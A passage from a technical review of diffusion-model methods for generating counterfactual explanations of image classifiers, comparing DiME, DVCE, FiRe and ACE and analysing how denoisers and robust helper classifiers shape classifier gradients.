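The clean image should reflect the edit so far. In another variant, Jeanneret and colleagues took every gradient at the unedited original. The flip rate fell to 70 per cent, and the FID on their small test sample roughly doubled, from 50.2 to 98.9.

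This denoising takes a lot of computation. Starting at step $\tau$ requires $\tau$ guided steps, plus $\tau-1$, $\tau-2$ and so on down to 1 for the clean images, for a total of $\tau(\tau+1)/2$ passes. For $\tau=60$ that is 1,830, consistent with the roughly 1,800 per explanation that Jeanneret and colleagues report. Doubling $\tau$ roughly quadruples the total. At the lowest classification weight the method flips 80.1 per cent of the images, and each of the others needs another full run.

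On CelebA's smile task, DiME's FID is 3.17, while the closest earlier method, DiVE, has 29.4. DiVE had no published flip rate, so Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed its edits and found that only 44.6 per cent changed the classifier's answer. With more optimisation steps, DiVE's flip rate rose to 92.0 per cent, but its FID worsened to 36.8, and a face-recognition network matched only 73.4 per cent of the edited faces to the originals. At similar flip rates, the FID gap is therefore wider than the published figures suggest. On the age task, DiME's FID is 4.15, against a published 33.8 for DiVE. DiME's face-matching rate falls from 98.3 per cent on the smile task to 95.3 per cent on the age task, possibly because signs of age, and therefore the gradient, are spread over the whole face.

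Because the process is random, repeated runs give different edits. Over five runs, the average perceptual distance between DiME's edits of the same face was 0.213, compared with 0.044 for DiVE, which has a term to encourage variety.

### DVCE: one estimate and two unit vectors

The faster method uses the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$, which takes a single pass of the network to compute. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, or DVCE, gives $\hat x_0$ to the explained classifier and backpropagates through that one pass to get a gradient with respect to $x_t$. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) contrasts DiME's roughly 1,800 steps with DVCE's single sampling run, which has 100 steps in the standard setting. Augustin and colleagues report that a batch of six edits takes three minutes on a V100 graphics card.

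The saving has a price, which Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, express as a misplaced average. Exact guidance would average the classifier's answers over all the clean images that might lie beneath the noise. The shortcut averages the images first and classifies the result:

$$\log\,\mathbb E\bigl[p(y\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]\quad\text{becomes}\quad\log p\bigl(y\,\big|\,\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\bigr)$$

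Suppose a noisy portrait is equally compatible with closed lips and with a broad grin. The classifier then has to judge a blurred mouth halfway between the two, which no real photograph would show. *ExpertGen* (2025) describes the same problem with early estimates, and notes that methods of this type usually need complicated optimisation schemes to compensate for the unreliable guidance. In practice, the loss of image quality can be modest. In the comparison in *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), FastDiME, which uses the one-step estimate in DiME, has an FID of 4.18 on the smile task, against 3.17 for DiME, and a slightly higher flip rate.

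DVCE's other contribution concerns the weights. Let $a_t=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)$ be the classifier's gradient and $b_t=\nabla_{x_t}d(x,\hat x_0)$ the gradient of the distance from the original, for which Augustin and colleagues use the sum of absolute pixel differences. The sizes of both vary from image to image and from classifier to classifier. $a_t$, for instance, shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain of the target class. A pair of weights that suits one picture can therefore fail on the next. DVCE divides each gradient by its own length:

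$$g_t=C_c\,\frac{a_t}{\lVert a_t\rVert_2}-C_d\,\frac{b_t}{\lVert b_t\rVert_2},\qquad \mu_t'=\mu_t+\Sigma_t\,\lVert\mu_t\rVert_2\;g_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary reverse step, and $\mu_t'$ is the shifted mean. Both directions now have length one, so their relative strength depends only on $C_c$ and $C_d$. The factor $\lVert\mu_t\rVert_2$ ties the size of the shift to the scale of the image. Augustin and colleagues use $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ throughout, which makes the pull back to the original 1.5 times as strong as the push towards the class.

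"Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations" compares its method, DVCE, with Blended Diffusion, a text-driven editing method that was adapted to the task and uses unnormalised gradients. With one setting, DVCE gave the target class a probability of at least 0.99 in all three edits. Blended Diffusion was run with two classifier weights and three distance weights, and its best distance weight varied by edit. The weakest was best for turning a keeshond into a chow (0.99), the strongest for a lynx into a cheetah (0.98), and the middle one for a weasel into a guinea pig (0.97). Its worst settings gave probabilities of only 0.07 for the chow and 0.05 for the guinea pig.

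Augustin and colleagues designed their ImageNet comparison so that a method could not get a good FID by leaving images unchanged. They split the classes into two halves, edited images from each half into related classes in the other, and compared the results with real training photographs from the target half. Unedited images score 41.5 on this test. The third method in the table, SVCE, is a plain gradient search within a limited distance of the original image and uses no generative model.

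| | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ distance (lower is closer) | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| $\ell_{1.5}$ distance | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| LPIPS, a distance between network features | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Mean probability of the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |

DVCE's counterfactuals are more realistic than SVCE's and about as valid, but somewhat less close to the original images. All these results use a robust classifier, because SVCE only works with robust classifiers. The table therefore shows that DVCE is a good way to turn useful gradients into realistic edits, but not that an ordinary classifier supplies such gradients.

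### What a denoiser does to a gradient

There is a reason to hope that it might. DVCE's gradient passes through the denoiser, and a good denoiser suppresses changes that don't look like data. By the chain rule, the classifier's gradient at $\hat x_0$ is multiplied by the denoiser's Jacobian $J_t$, the matrix that records how far each pixel of the estimate moves when a pixel of the noisy image moves. For an ideal denoiser, Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, prove that

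$$J_t=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\operatorname{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

The covariance describes the variation among the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ once noised. If these images do not vary along some direction, the covariance along that direction is zero, and so is the gradient's component along it.

The proof is short when the noise is simply added, $x_t=x_0+\sigma\epsilon$. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) derives a version of it from Bayes' rule. The log-probability of a particular clean image $x_0$ given $x_t$ has the gradient $(x_0-\hat x_0)/\sigma^2$ with respect to $x_t$. Differentiating the average $\hat x_0=\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]$ then gives

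$$J=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[x_0(x_0-\hat x_0)^\top\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\operatorname{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

Take the classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$ again, whose gradient is $(1,10)$. This time the data don't lie exactly on a line. The two coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, so the data form a long, thin cloud along the $x_1$ axis. The ideal denoiser multiplies a coordinate of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, and the gradient that comes back through it is

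$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2},\ 10\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.01+\sigma^2}\right)$$

With noise of standard deviation 1, the filtered gradient is about $(0.50,\,0.10)$, so it points mostly along the cloud, whereas the raw gradient pointed almost entirely across it. With noise of 0.01, the gradient is back to about $(1.0,\,9.9)$, as if there were no denoiser. The two components are equal at a noise of about 0.32, and below that the fragile direction dominates again. This happens because the denoiser can only remove what is distinguishable from data, and at very low noise a small value of $x_2$ is not.

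Theoretical results are more encouraging for data with no thickness. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) assume that the data fill a flat subspace of the input space. They prove that a raw gradient perpendicular to the subspace can leave samples well outside it, while a gradient taken through the ideal denoised estimate stays inside it at every noise level. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) treats a curved surface and finds that the covariance across it is smaller than the covariance along it by a factor of roughly (noise / radius of curvature)². If the noise is a tenth of the radius, the covariance across the surface is about a hundredth of the covariance along it. The filter therefore gets better on such a surface as the noise falls, whereas it gets worse in the Gaussian cloud because the cloud has a thickness of 0.1, which lets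 the fragile direction through once the noise is smaller than that. Photographs probably have some thickness too, since grain and fine texture vary from one picture to the next.

Trained denoisers also fall short of the ideal. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian, like a covariance matrix, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Hen and colleagues found that the Jacobian of an ImageNet model trained by Dhariwal and Nichol, who also supplied DVCE's diffusion model, was clearly asymmetric and had negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the denoiser reverses the gradient instead of damping it.

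DVCE's normalisation can also undo part of the filtering. At noise 1, a gradient of $(0,10)$ shrinks to about $(0,\,0.10)$, but DVCE then divides it by its length, which gives $(0,1)$, a full-strength push in the fragile direction. Normalising is harmless only if the classifier's gradient already has a reasonable component along the data.

DiME doesn't use the Jacobian, and for a linear classifier its rescaled gradient is the raw gradient that Guo, Yuan and colleagues warn about. DiME filters the push afterwards, when the next round of denoising shrinks whatever the push added in the $x_2$ direction, by the same factor on average in the Gaussian example. This filter also weakens at low noise.

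It helps to start at a fairly high noise level, so that the decisive pushes happen while the filter works, and to keep the late pushes small. A higher start loses more of the original image, so the choice depends on how much loss a user will accept. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, DiME's start 30 per cent of the way up makes the noise about 1.2 times as strong as the remaining image, while DVCE's start at the halfway point makes it 3.4 times as strong. When Jeanneret and colleagues raised the start from step 50 to 60 and then 70, the flip rate rose from 92.4 to 97.9 and then 99.7 per cent, but the pixel distance from the original grew by 18 per cent in all and the FID worsened. Augustin and colleagues compared starts at 25, 50 and 75 per cent and judged 50 per cent the best compromise between closeness, realism and visible class features.

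### When guidance turns into an attack

On ImageNet, even with the denoised estimate, Augustin and colleagues got almost invisible changes when they used an ordinary classifier, a Swin transformer. It labelled an altered ladybird image "weevil" with a probability of 0.99, although a viewer would still call it a ladybird. It gave an altered ringlet butterfly a 0.47 probability of being a "monarch", again without any meaningful change to the image. With a robust classifier, the same procedure produced visible features of both target classes. Augustin and colleagues blame the noisy gradients of ordinary classifiers, so they also use a robust classifier's gradient.

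Shen and colleagues found the same weakness in image generation. They used a ResNet-50, trained on clean images, to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". The classifier's loss fell low in both a successful run and a failed one. So with counterfactuals, we can't tell from a high flip rate whether the guidance has worked.

Their explanation starts from what noise does to a classifier. If a loss never exceeds $C$, then its average over Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma_t$ has a slope of at most

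$$\frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

An adversarial example needs a steep slope, because a tiny change to the image has to change the classifier's answer a lot. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to the averaged loss, so it has no very steep slopes at high noise. Training only on clean images imposes no such limit. To show the difference, Shen and colleagues started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced recognisable traces of a cockerel and a goldfinch, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not.

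As a partial remedy, they average the gradient over several copies of the denoised estimate, each shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered. Averaging tends to cancel patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. With ten kinds of alteration, the ResNet-50's accumulated gradient began to show the colour and shape of the target. They combined this with an adaptive step size and tested it on text-guided generation. One version of the image-and-text network CLIP guided the generation and another scored it, so an image that merely fooled the first would gain little. Their method scored 27.7, against 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier ones. They concede that adversarial gradients can't be eliminated entirely without training. The averaging also suppresses any position-dependent feature that the classifier really uses, which is a drawback when the image is meant to explain the classifier.

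DiME produces visible smiles with an ordinary DenseNet121, while DVCE achieves almost nothing with an ordinary Swin transformer. Possible reasons are that DiME's classifier receives a sharp image instead of a blurred estimate, its diffusion model was trained only on faces, and its task has two classes instead of a thousand. Neither paper isolates the cause. Jeanneret and colleagues observe that too strong a gradient in DiME adds noise unlike what the diffusion model was trained to remove. The model turns this noise into artefacts, which may happen to match patterns that affect the classifier.

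### Staying at one noise level

Most faster methods still step down through a series of noise levels, but reduce the computation spent on clean images or the area they edit. FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, uses a single noise level, mixing 60 per cent of the original image with 40 per cent noise. A network trained for the purpose predicts a clean image from this mixture in one pass, with better quality than the usual one-step estimate. The classifier being explained scores the clean image, and FiRe passes the gradient back through the network to adjust the noisy version. It repeats this up to 15 times, making the adjustment stronger or weaker depending on how far the classifier's output is from the target, and stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Masks confine the changes to the region with the largest gradients.

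FiRe produces 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent method in the comparison. On this task, FiRe has an FID of 0.69 and a flip rate of 100 per cent. Its predictor must be trained separately for each image dataset. For CelebA, training took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards.

Only part of the gain in quality comes from the fixed noise level. On larger face images, Zeng and colleagues tested the same predictor without masks, using either a descending series of noise levels or a fixed one. Fixing the level raised the flip rate from 90.3 to 95.2 per cent and improved the FID from 31.5 to 19.1. Adding the masks lowered the FID to 4.0, and adding the adaptive push and early stopping lowered it to 2.0.

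FiRe also allows a cleaner test of the noise level than DiME or DVCE, because only one level is in play at a time:

| Share of noise | Flip rate (%) | FID | Other face attributes changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3 | 5.37 | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 99.9 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 99.9 | 8.14 | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 12.6 | 2.20 |

The decline above 0.4 is expected, since more noise destroys more of the original. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower flip rate at 0.2 to a lack of room for editing. That doesn't explain why the edits at 0.2 are also less realistic than those at 0.4 and change more than twice as many unrelated attributes. A weaker filter on the classifier's gradient would explain this, but they did not measure the gradient.

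## Can a robust classifier clean up the gradients, and at what price?

On ImageNet, the denoiser alone did not make an ordinary classifier's gradient useful. Augustin and colleagues also tried averaging the gradient over altered copies of the image, but this did not help either. They therefore added the gradient of a second, robust classifier. The gradients of robust classifiers look surprisingly like pictures of the class.

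### Gradients that look like pictures

The gradient of a classifier's score has one value for every pixel and colour channel, so it can be displayed as an image. For an ordinary network this image looks like noise, but for a robust one it tends to show recognisable parts of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with observing this first. Santurkar and colleagues then synthesised rudimentary images by repeatedly following the gradient of a class's score in a single robust classifier, which had not been trained to generate images. Kaur and colleagues found the same alignment in classifiers made robust by averaging over random noise, so it does not depend on training with adversarial examples. Conversely, Ganz and colleagues made classifiers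 more robust by training them to have aligned gradients.

With a robust classifier, a plain attack can serve as a counterfactual. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls robustness a necessary requirement for making counterfactuals directly in pixels. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, developed SVCE, DVCE's baseline, to get edits that depend on the classifier alone. It looks for the image that gives target class $k$ the highest probability within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x_0$:

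$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^d,\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\ \log \hat p(k\mid x)$$

This is a targeted attack with an unusual distance, $p=1.5$. In each round, the search replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, finds the best allowed image for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$, and we ignore the limits on brightness, the best change is

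$$\delta_i\ \propto\ \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

With $p=2$, the change is proportional to the gradient, and many small changes in the background add up to visible ones. With $p=1.5$, it is proportional to the square of the gradient, so a value with a tenth of the gradient changes a hundredth as much. As $p$ approaches 1, almost all the change is concentrated in a few pixels, which take on unnatural colours.

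Boreiko and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge edits of 94 images. The researchers saw meaningful features of the target class in 63.1 per cent of the edits with $p=1.5$, 64.0 per cent with $p=2$ and 37.5 per cent with $p=1$. The edits with $p=1.5$ did best on subtlety (49.1 per cent) and realism, but the researchers considered only 38.2 per cent of them realistic. The same search on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached high confidence without adding any features of the target class.

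### Why robustness has this effect

Srinivas and colleagues explain the alignment by comparing two kinds of sensitivity. Take a point on the data manifold and add a small random perturbation $u$. Let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of $u$ that points away from the manifold, and let $\nabla^{\text{on}}f$ be the part of the gradient that lies along it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, as the noise becomes very small,

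$$\frac{\mathbb E\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb E\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2}\;=\;\frac{\lVert\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the share of the classifier's sensitivity that comes from leaving the manifold, and the right side is the share of its squared gradient that points off the manifold. So if moving off the manifold doesn't change a classifier's output, its gradient points along the manifold, where changes look like differences between real images.

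For the linear classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$, with all data on the line $x_2=0$, both shares are $100/101$, or 99 per cent. One way to make a classifier robust is to penalise the size of its gradient during training. Here, reducing the weight of 10 to zero does not affect accuracy, because $x_2$ is zero at every data point, whereas reducing the weight on $x_1$ weakens the evidence the classifier needs. Although the penalty treats all directions alike, it therefore first removes the parts of the gradient that do not lie along the data.

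Srinivas and colleagues tested this on small ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. They estimated the directions along the manifold with an autoencoder, and measured alignment as the perceptual similarity between a classifier's gradient and the direction in which a diffusion model would move the image. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. More robust training reduced sensitivity off the manifold, left sensitivity along it roughly constant, and improved alignment. Beyond a certain point, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the manifold, and both accuracy and alignment fell.

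Boreiko and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, training against perturbations of size 0.1 was too weak to give good counterfactuals, sizes from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and size 1 brought more artefacts. Srinivas and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous proof that robust training of deep networks must favour the manifold, but they have stronger evidence that this preference is linked to readable gradients.

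A readable gradient can extend beyond the object. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier's gradient ignores anything independent of the class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same places. But in a large dataset with many classes, the background often predicts the class, so even a perfect classifier would respond to it.

### Why not explain the robust classifier instead?

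A developer could train a robust copy of the deployed classifier and explain the copy instead. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a method must be able to explain a classifier whatever its characteristics. Boreiko and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 is right on 57.5 per cent of ImageNet's test images, against 76.0 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, so on at least 18.5 per cent of the images the ordinary network is right and the robust one is wrong. For those images, explaining the robust network would mean explaining an answer that the deployed classifier did not give.

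Two classifiers may assign the same labels but rely on different features. In the earlier case where $x_2$ does predict the class, with data at $(2,0.1)$ and $(-2,-0.1)$, $f=x_1+10x_2$ gets a third of its score from $x_2$. Weight decay, the linear counterpart of the gradient penalty, aligns the weights with the data, so the weight on $x_2$ becomes a twentieth of the weight on $x_1$. The new classifier gets only 0.25% of its score from $x_2$. Both classifiers label every point correctly, but an edit made for the new one would barely change $x_2$.

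Still, a robust classifier can suggest which spurious features to check for. SVCE edits towards "Granny Smith", an apple variety, repeatedly contained text-like marks. Boreiko and colleagues found that 90 of the 1,300 training images of that class carry a watermark, 53 of them from the same picture agency. They then added the agency's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images classified as "Granny Smith" that belong to that class.

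| Classifier | Accuracy on original images (%) | "Granny Smith" precision (%) | Precision with watermark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 53.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 68.3 |

The watermark misled all three classifiers, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost more precision than the robust one. Establishing this required a test on the ordinary classifiers, because the edit alone provided only a hypothesis about them.

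### The cone projection

DVCE keeps the ordinary classifier as the one to be explained and uses the robust ResNet-50 from SVCE as a helper. Let $v$ be the explained classifier's gradient for the target class and $w$ the robust helper's gradient, both taken through the denoised estimate. All directions within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$ form a cone. Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha=30°$ and move $w$ into this cone:

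$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if the angle between } v \text{ and } w \text{ is at most } \alpha\\ \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},\qquad w_\perp=w-\frac{\langle w,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v$$

The vector $w_\perp$ is the robust gradient minus its component along $v$, and $u$ is the direction on the edge of the cone closest to $w$. DVCE scales $P(w)$ to unit length and uses it in place of the explained classifier's gradient.

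Augustin and colleagues argue that for any $\alpha$ below 90 degrees, the result always raises the explained classifier's target-class score. Since $u$ makes an angle of 30 degrees with $v$, a small step along $u$ does raise it. But the formula multiplies $u$ by $\langle u,w\rangle$, which can be negative. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients,

$$\langle u,w\rangle=\lVert w\rVert\cos(\theta-\alpha)$$

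With $\alpha=30°$, this is negative once $\theta$ exceeds $120°$. The formula as printed then returns a vector pointing along $-u$, and a small step in that direction lowers the explained classifier's score. Scaling the vector to length one makes it a full-strength step in the wrong direction. A true projection, the nearest point of the cone, would be zero here.

The printed formula gives a better guarantee for the robust classifier's score. The inner product of $\langle u,w\rangle u$ with $w$ is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which is never negative, so to first order a step along this vector never lowers that score.

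The error probably affects few steps. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always within a degree of perpendicular. The gradients would have to oppose each other strongly to be more than 120 degrees apart.

The perpendicular case is therefore the one to work out. There $w_\perp=w$, and after scaling the result is

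$$0.87\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+0.50\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The explained classifier has the larger weight, but the Swin transformer's gradient alone had changed hardly anything visible. If the explained classifier's part is invisible noise, the visible changes come from the robust classifier. This is an inference from the formula that Augustin and colleagues do not draw. They describe the projection as a way to reduce the noise in the explained classifier's gradient, but it also adds $w_\perp$. Because $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to $v$, a small step along it leaves the explained classifier's score unchanged.

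Adding a third feature to the linear example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the feature is easy to see but the explained classifier ignores it, so that classifier's gradient is $(1,10,0)$. Suppose also that the robust helper relies only on the third feature, so its gradient is $(0,0,1)$. The combined direction is about $(0.09,\,0.86,\,0.50)$. The edit would be valid, but if $x_2$ is invisible, the viewer would mainly see a change in $x_3$, which the explained classifier ignores, while about 99 per cent of the rise in that classifier's score would come from $x_2$.

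Augustin and colleagues' test of the angle fits this inference. With cones of 15 degrees or less, the edits often showed no features of the target class, but at 30 degrees and above, all their examples showed such features. When the gradients are perpendicular, widening the cone from 15 to 30 degrees raises the helper's weight from 0.26 to 0.50. They chose 30 degrees rather than a larger angle to stay close to the classifier they wanted to explain.

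Using a robust classifier also has practical drawbacks. Augustin and colleagues report that a batch of six edits takes five minutes with the projection and three without it, and they acknowledge that robust classifiers can be hard to train. A hospital that wants to explain a scan classifier, for example, would need a robust classifier trained on similar scans.

### Whose features does the viewer see?

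Schrodi, Farid and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the robust classifier's features hide whatever the explained classifier might have contributed to a DVCE edit. They used DVCE to turn a tench into an eel and a bulbul into a goldfinch, with and without the explained classifier, and the two versions of each edit looked very similar. They see the same resemblance in Augustin and colleagues' own pictures of the ladybird and the ringlet butterfly.

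An earlier version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that, over 100 images and 100 time steps, about 97.73 per cent of the gradient pairs were more than 60 degrees apart, so DVCE almost always had to move the robust gradient to the edge of the cone. This confirms that the two classifiers' gradients rarely point in similar directions, but the angle alone doesn't show which classifier determines the visible result. The pictures are more direct evidence, though there are few of them and the authors judged them by eye.

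The robust classifier can also add its own class features, which undermines the reason for choosing a diffusion model without class labels. It can do this because it has learned all the ImageNet classes and its gradients, by Srinivas and colleagues' measure, resemble those of a generative model.

In their defence, Augustin and colleagues show edits for three ordinary classifiers: a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet. The edits differ even though the helper and the random seed stay the same, so the classifier being explained must influence the picture. For "church" and "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, the roofs and towers seem to vary with the classifier. It's less clear that these differences reflect what each classifier bases its decisions on, since even meaningless guidance from a classifier could lead the diffusion model to draw a different tower.

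They also swapped the helper for two other robust networks, both transformers. For a given explained classifier, the edits changed about as little as they do between random seeds. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular helper. But Srinivas and colleagues' account suggests that robust classifiers may all have similar gradients. If so, swapping helpers would change little even if the helper supplied every visible feature.

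The watermark gives a better test because it is a known peculiarity of the helper. When Augustin and colleagues explained the robust ResNet-50 itself, edits towards "Granny Smith" contained text. When they explained the Swin transformer and the ConvNeXt, they saw no text, although it should have appeared if the helper simply imposed its features. They suggest that these two networks lost the association because they first trained on a larger dataset, but say that this needs closer analysis. The comparison rests on a few pictures and one class, so it rules out complete control by the helper but not a large influence.

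Which network a feature came from matters less if the explained classifier responds to it. One could test this by editing an image with the robust helper alone and running the explained classifier on the result. If the prediction changes, the edit is a genuine counterfactual for that classifier. It may still be a poor guide to what the classifier relies on most, because the helper determined which features changed. If the prediction changes only after adding the explained classifier's own gradient, the decisive part of the edit may be invisible.

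## Does denoising turn an attack on the classifier into an explanation?

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* needed a robust helper classifier on ImageNet, and *Back to the Feature* (2025) repeats the objection that the edits then depend on the helper as well as on the explained classifier. Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), a 2023 method by Jeanneret and colleagues, needs no helper. It attacks the explained classifier directly, but passes the attacked image through a diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. If the diffusion model removes faint patterns, only a larger change to the image can change the prediction.

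### An attack through a filter

ACE's filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to an image up to a low noise level $\tau$ and then denoises it. For an original $x$ and a target class $y'$, the method searches for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ L_{\text{class}}\bigl(F_\tau(x');y'\bigr)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

These are Wachter's two terms again, except that the classifier receives the filtered image. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $d$ is either an $\ell_1$ distance, based on absolute pixel differences, or an $\ell_2$ distance, based on squared ones. Each round of the search has four steps:

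1. Add fresh noise to the current image, up to step 5 of 50 for the CelebA faces.
2. Denoise it in five steps.
3. Give the result to the explained classifier and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier and all five denoising steps to the image as it was before the noise, and update that image by PGD.

The attack runs for 50 rounds. Unlike standard PGD, it doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so only the distance term keeps the image close to the original.

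ACE can use the backpropagation that DiME avoided because its shortened schedule removes the noise in a few large steps, though this reduces image quality somewhat. Jeanneret and colleagues count about 500 diffusion iterations per explanation, which is consistent with 50 rounds of five forward and five backward passes. They report that ACE is 3.6 times as fast as DiME.

Jeanneret and colleagues chose ACE's noise level so that an unedited image looks much the same after filtering and keeps its class. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, starting 10 per cent of the way up makes the noise about a third as strong as the remaining image, much weaker than in DiME. For driving scenes, ACE goes only 5 per cent of the way up, and Jeanneret and colleagues trained that diffusion model on only the first quarter of the noise range.

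### Masking and repainting

The attack produces what Jeanneret and colleagues call a pre-explanation. It may contain unrealistic artefacts, or changes unrelated to the target class, such as a different hairstyle in an edit towards "smiling". A second stage tries to remove both.

It first sums the absolute differences between the pre-explanation and the original over the colour channels and divides the sums by the largest one. It then widens the changed areas with a 15-by-15-pixel square and keeps everything above a threshold, 0.15 for CelebA. The resulting mask $m$ is 1 where the edit may stay and 0 elsewhere.

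Simply pasting the masked region into the original could leave visible edges. ACE therefore adapts RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of an image. It adds noise to the pre-explanation once more and denoises it, but before each denoising step it restores the original outside the mask:

$$x_t'=m\,x_t+(1-m)\,x_t^{\text{orig}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the edited image at noise level $t$, and $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original with the same amount of noise. The denoiser receives the combined image $x_t'$, so it can fit the edit to its surroundings. Outside the mask, the final image matches the original.

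The mask removes changes that are weak compared with the strongest one, unless they are near it in the image. If a face's mouth has changed a lot, the mask protects against a faint pattern spread over the background, but less well against one around the mouth, because the widened mask covers that area too. A pattern of equal strength everywhere would pass completely, since the change at every pixel would be near the maximum. Only the denoiser can remove the pattern in these last two cases.

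### Results in 2023 and since

On CelebA, ACE with the $\ell_1$ distance has an FID of 1.27 for the smile task and 1.45 for the age task, against 3.17 and 4.15 for DiME. The gap is wider on larger face images (3.21 against 18.1 for smiles). On the driving scenes of BDD100k, where the classifier decides between "forward" and "slow down", ACE has an FID of 1.02 and a flip rate of 99.9 per cent, against 7.94 and 90.5 per cent for DiME.

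ACE leads partly because it leaves more of each image unedited, which lowers FID. Jeanneret and colleagues point out this bias and add a split FID, which compares the edits with photographs other than their own originals. The smile scores are much closer on this measure, at 3.97 for ACE and 4.89 for DiME. ACE's edits of the same face vary less, with an average perceptual distance of 0.110 between them, against 0.213 for DiME.

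ACE no longer has the best scores. In a comparison that Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, FiRe has a smile FID of 0.69 and MaskDiME 0.71. In the original ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues claimed flip rates of at least 95 per cent for all versions of the method, apparently not counting ImageNet, but Zeng and colleagues list 84.3 per cent for smiles and 77.5 per cent for age with the $\ell_2$ distance.

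The ImageNet results matter more for the dispute over attacks, because Augustin and colleagues had obtained almost invisible changes there with an ordinary classifier. ACE explained an ordinary ResNet-50 on three pairs of classes, with these flip rates:

| Pair of classes | $\ell_1$ distance (%) | $\ell_2$ distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) | 47 | 81 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77 | 95 |
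| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85 | 97 |

In the published examples, the edits visibly give a horse stripes, a cougar spots and a cat fluffier fur. Some edits from zebra to sorrel also add a stable-like background. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on context as well as on the animal, and that ImageNet remains a challenge. So a denoiser can sometimes produce semantic changes with an ordinary ImageNet classifier and no robust helper. The comparison with Augustin and colleagues' work is limited, though, because it rests on only three class pairs and the two groups used different networks.

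Jeanneret and colleagues also tried the C&W attack and plain gradient descent in place of PGD. Both produced semantic changes but needed twice as many rounds. This suggests that the visible changes come from the filter and don't depend on one particular attack.

But a visible change may still not make sense. To change the classifier's decision from "forward" to "slow down", or the reverse, ACE adds traffic-light colours to buildings. This is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion, because coloured windows give a driver no reason to brake. It is also informative, since it suggests that the classifier reacts to such colours wherever they appear. ACE's face edits also suggested two features that the classifier uses, which photographs of real people confirmed.

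### What purification can remove

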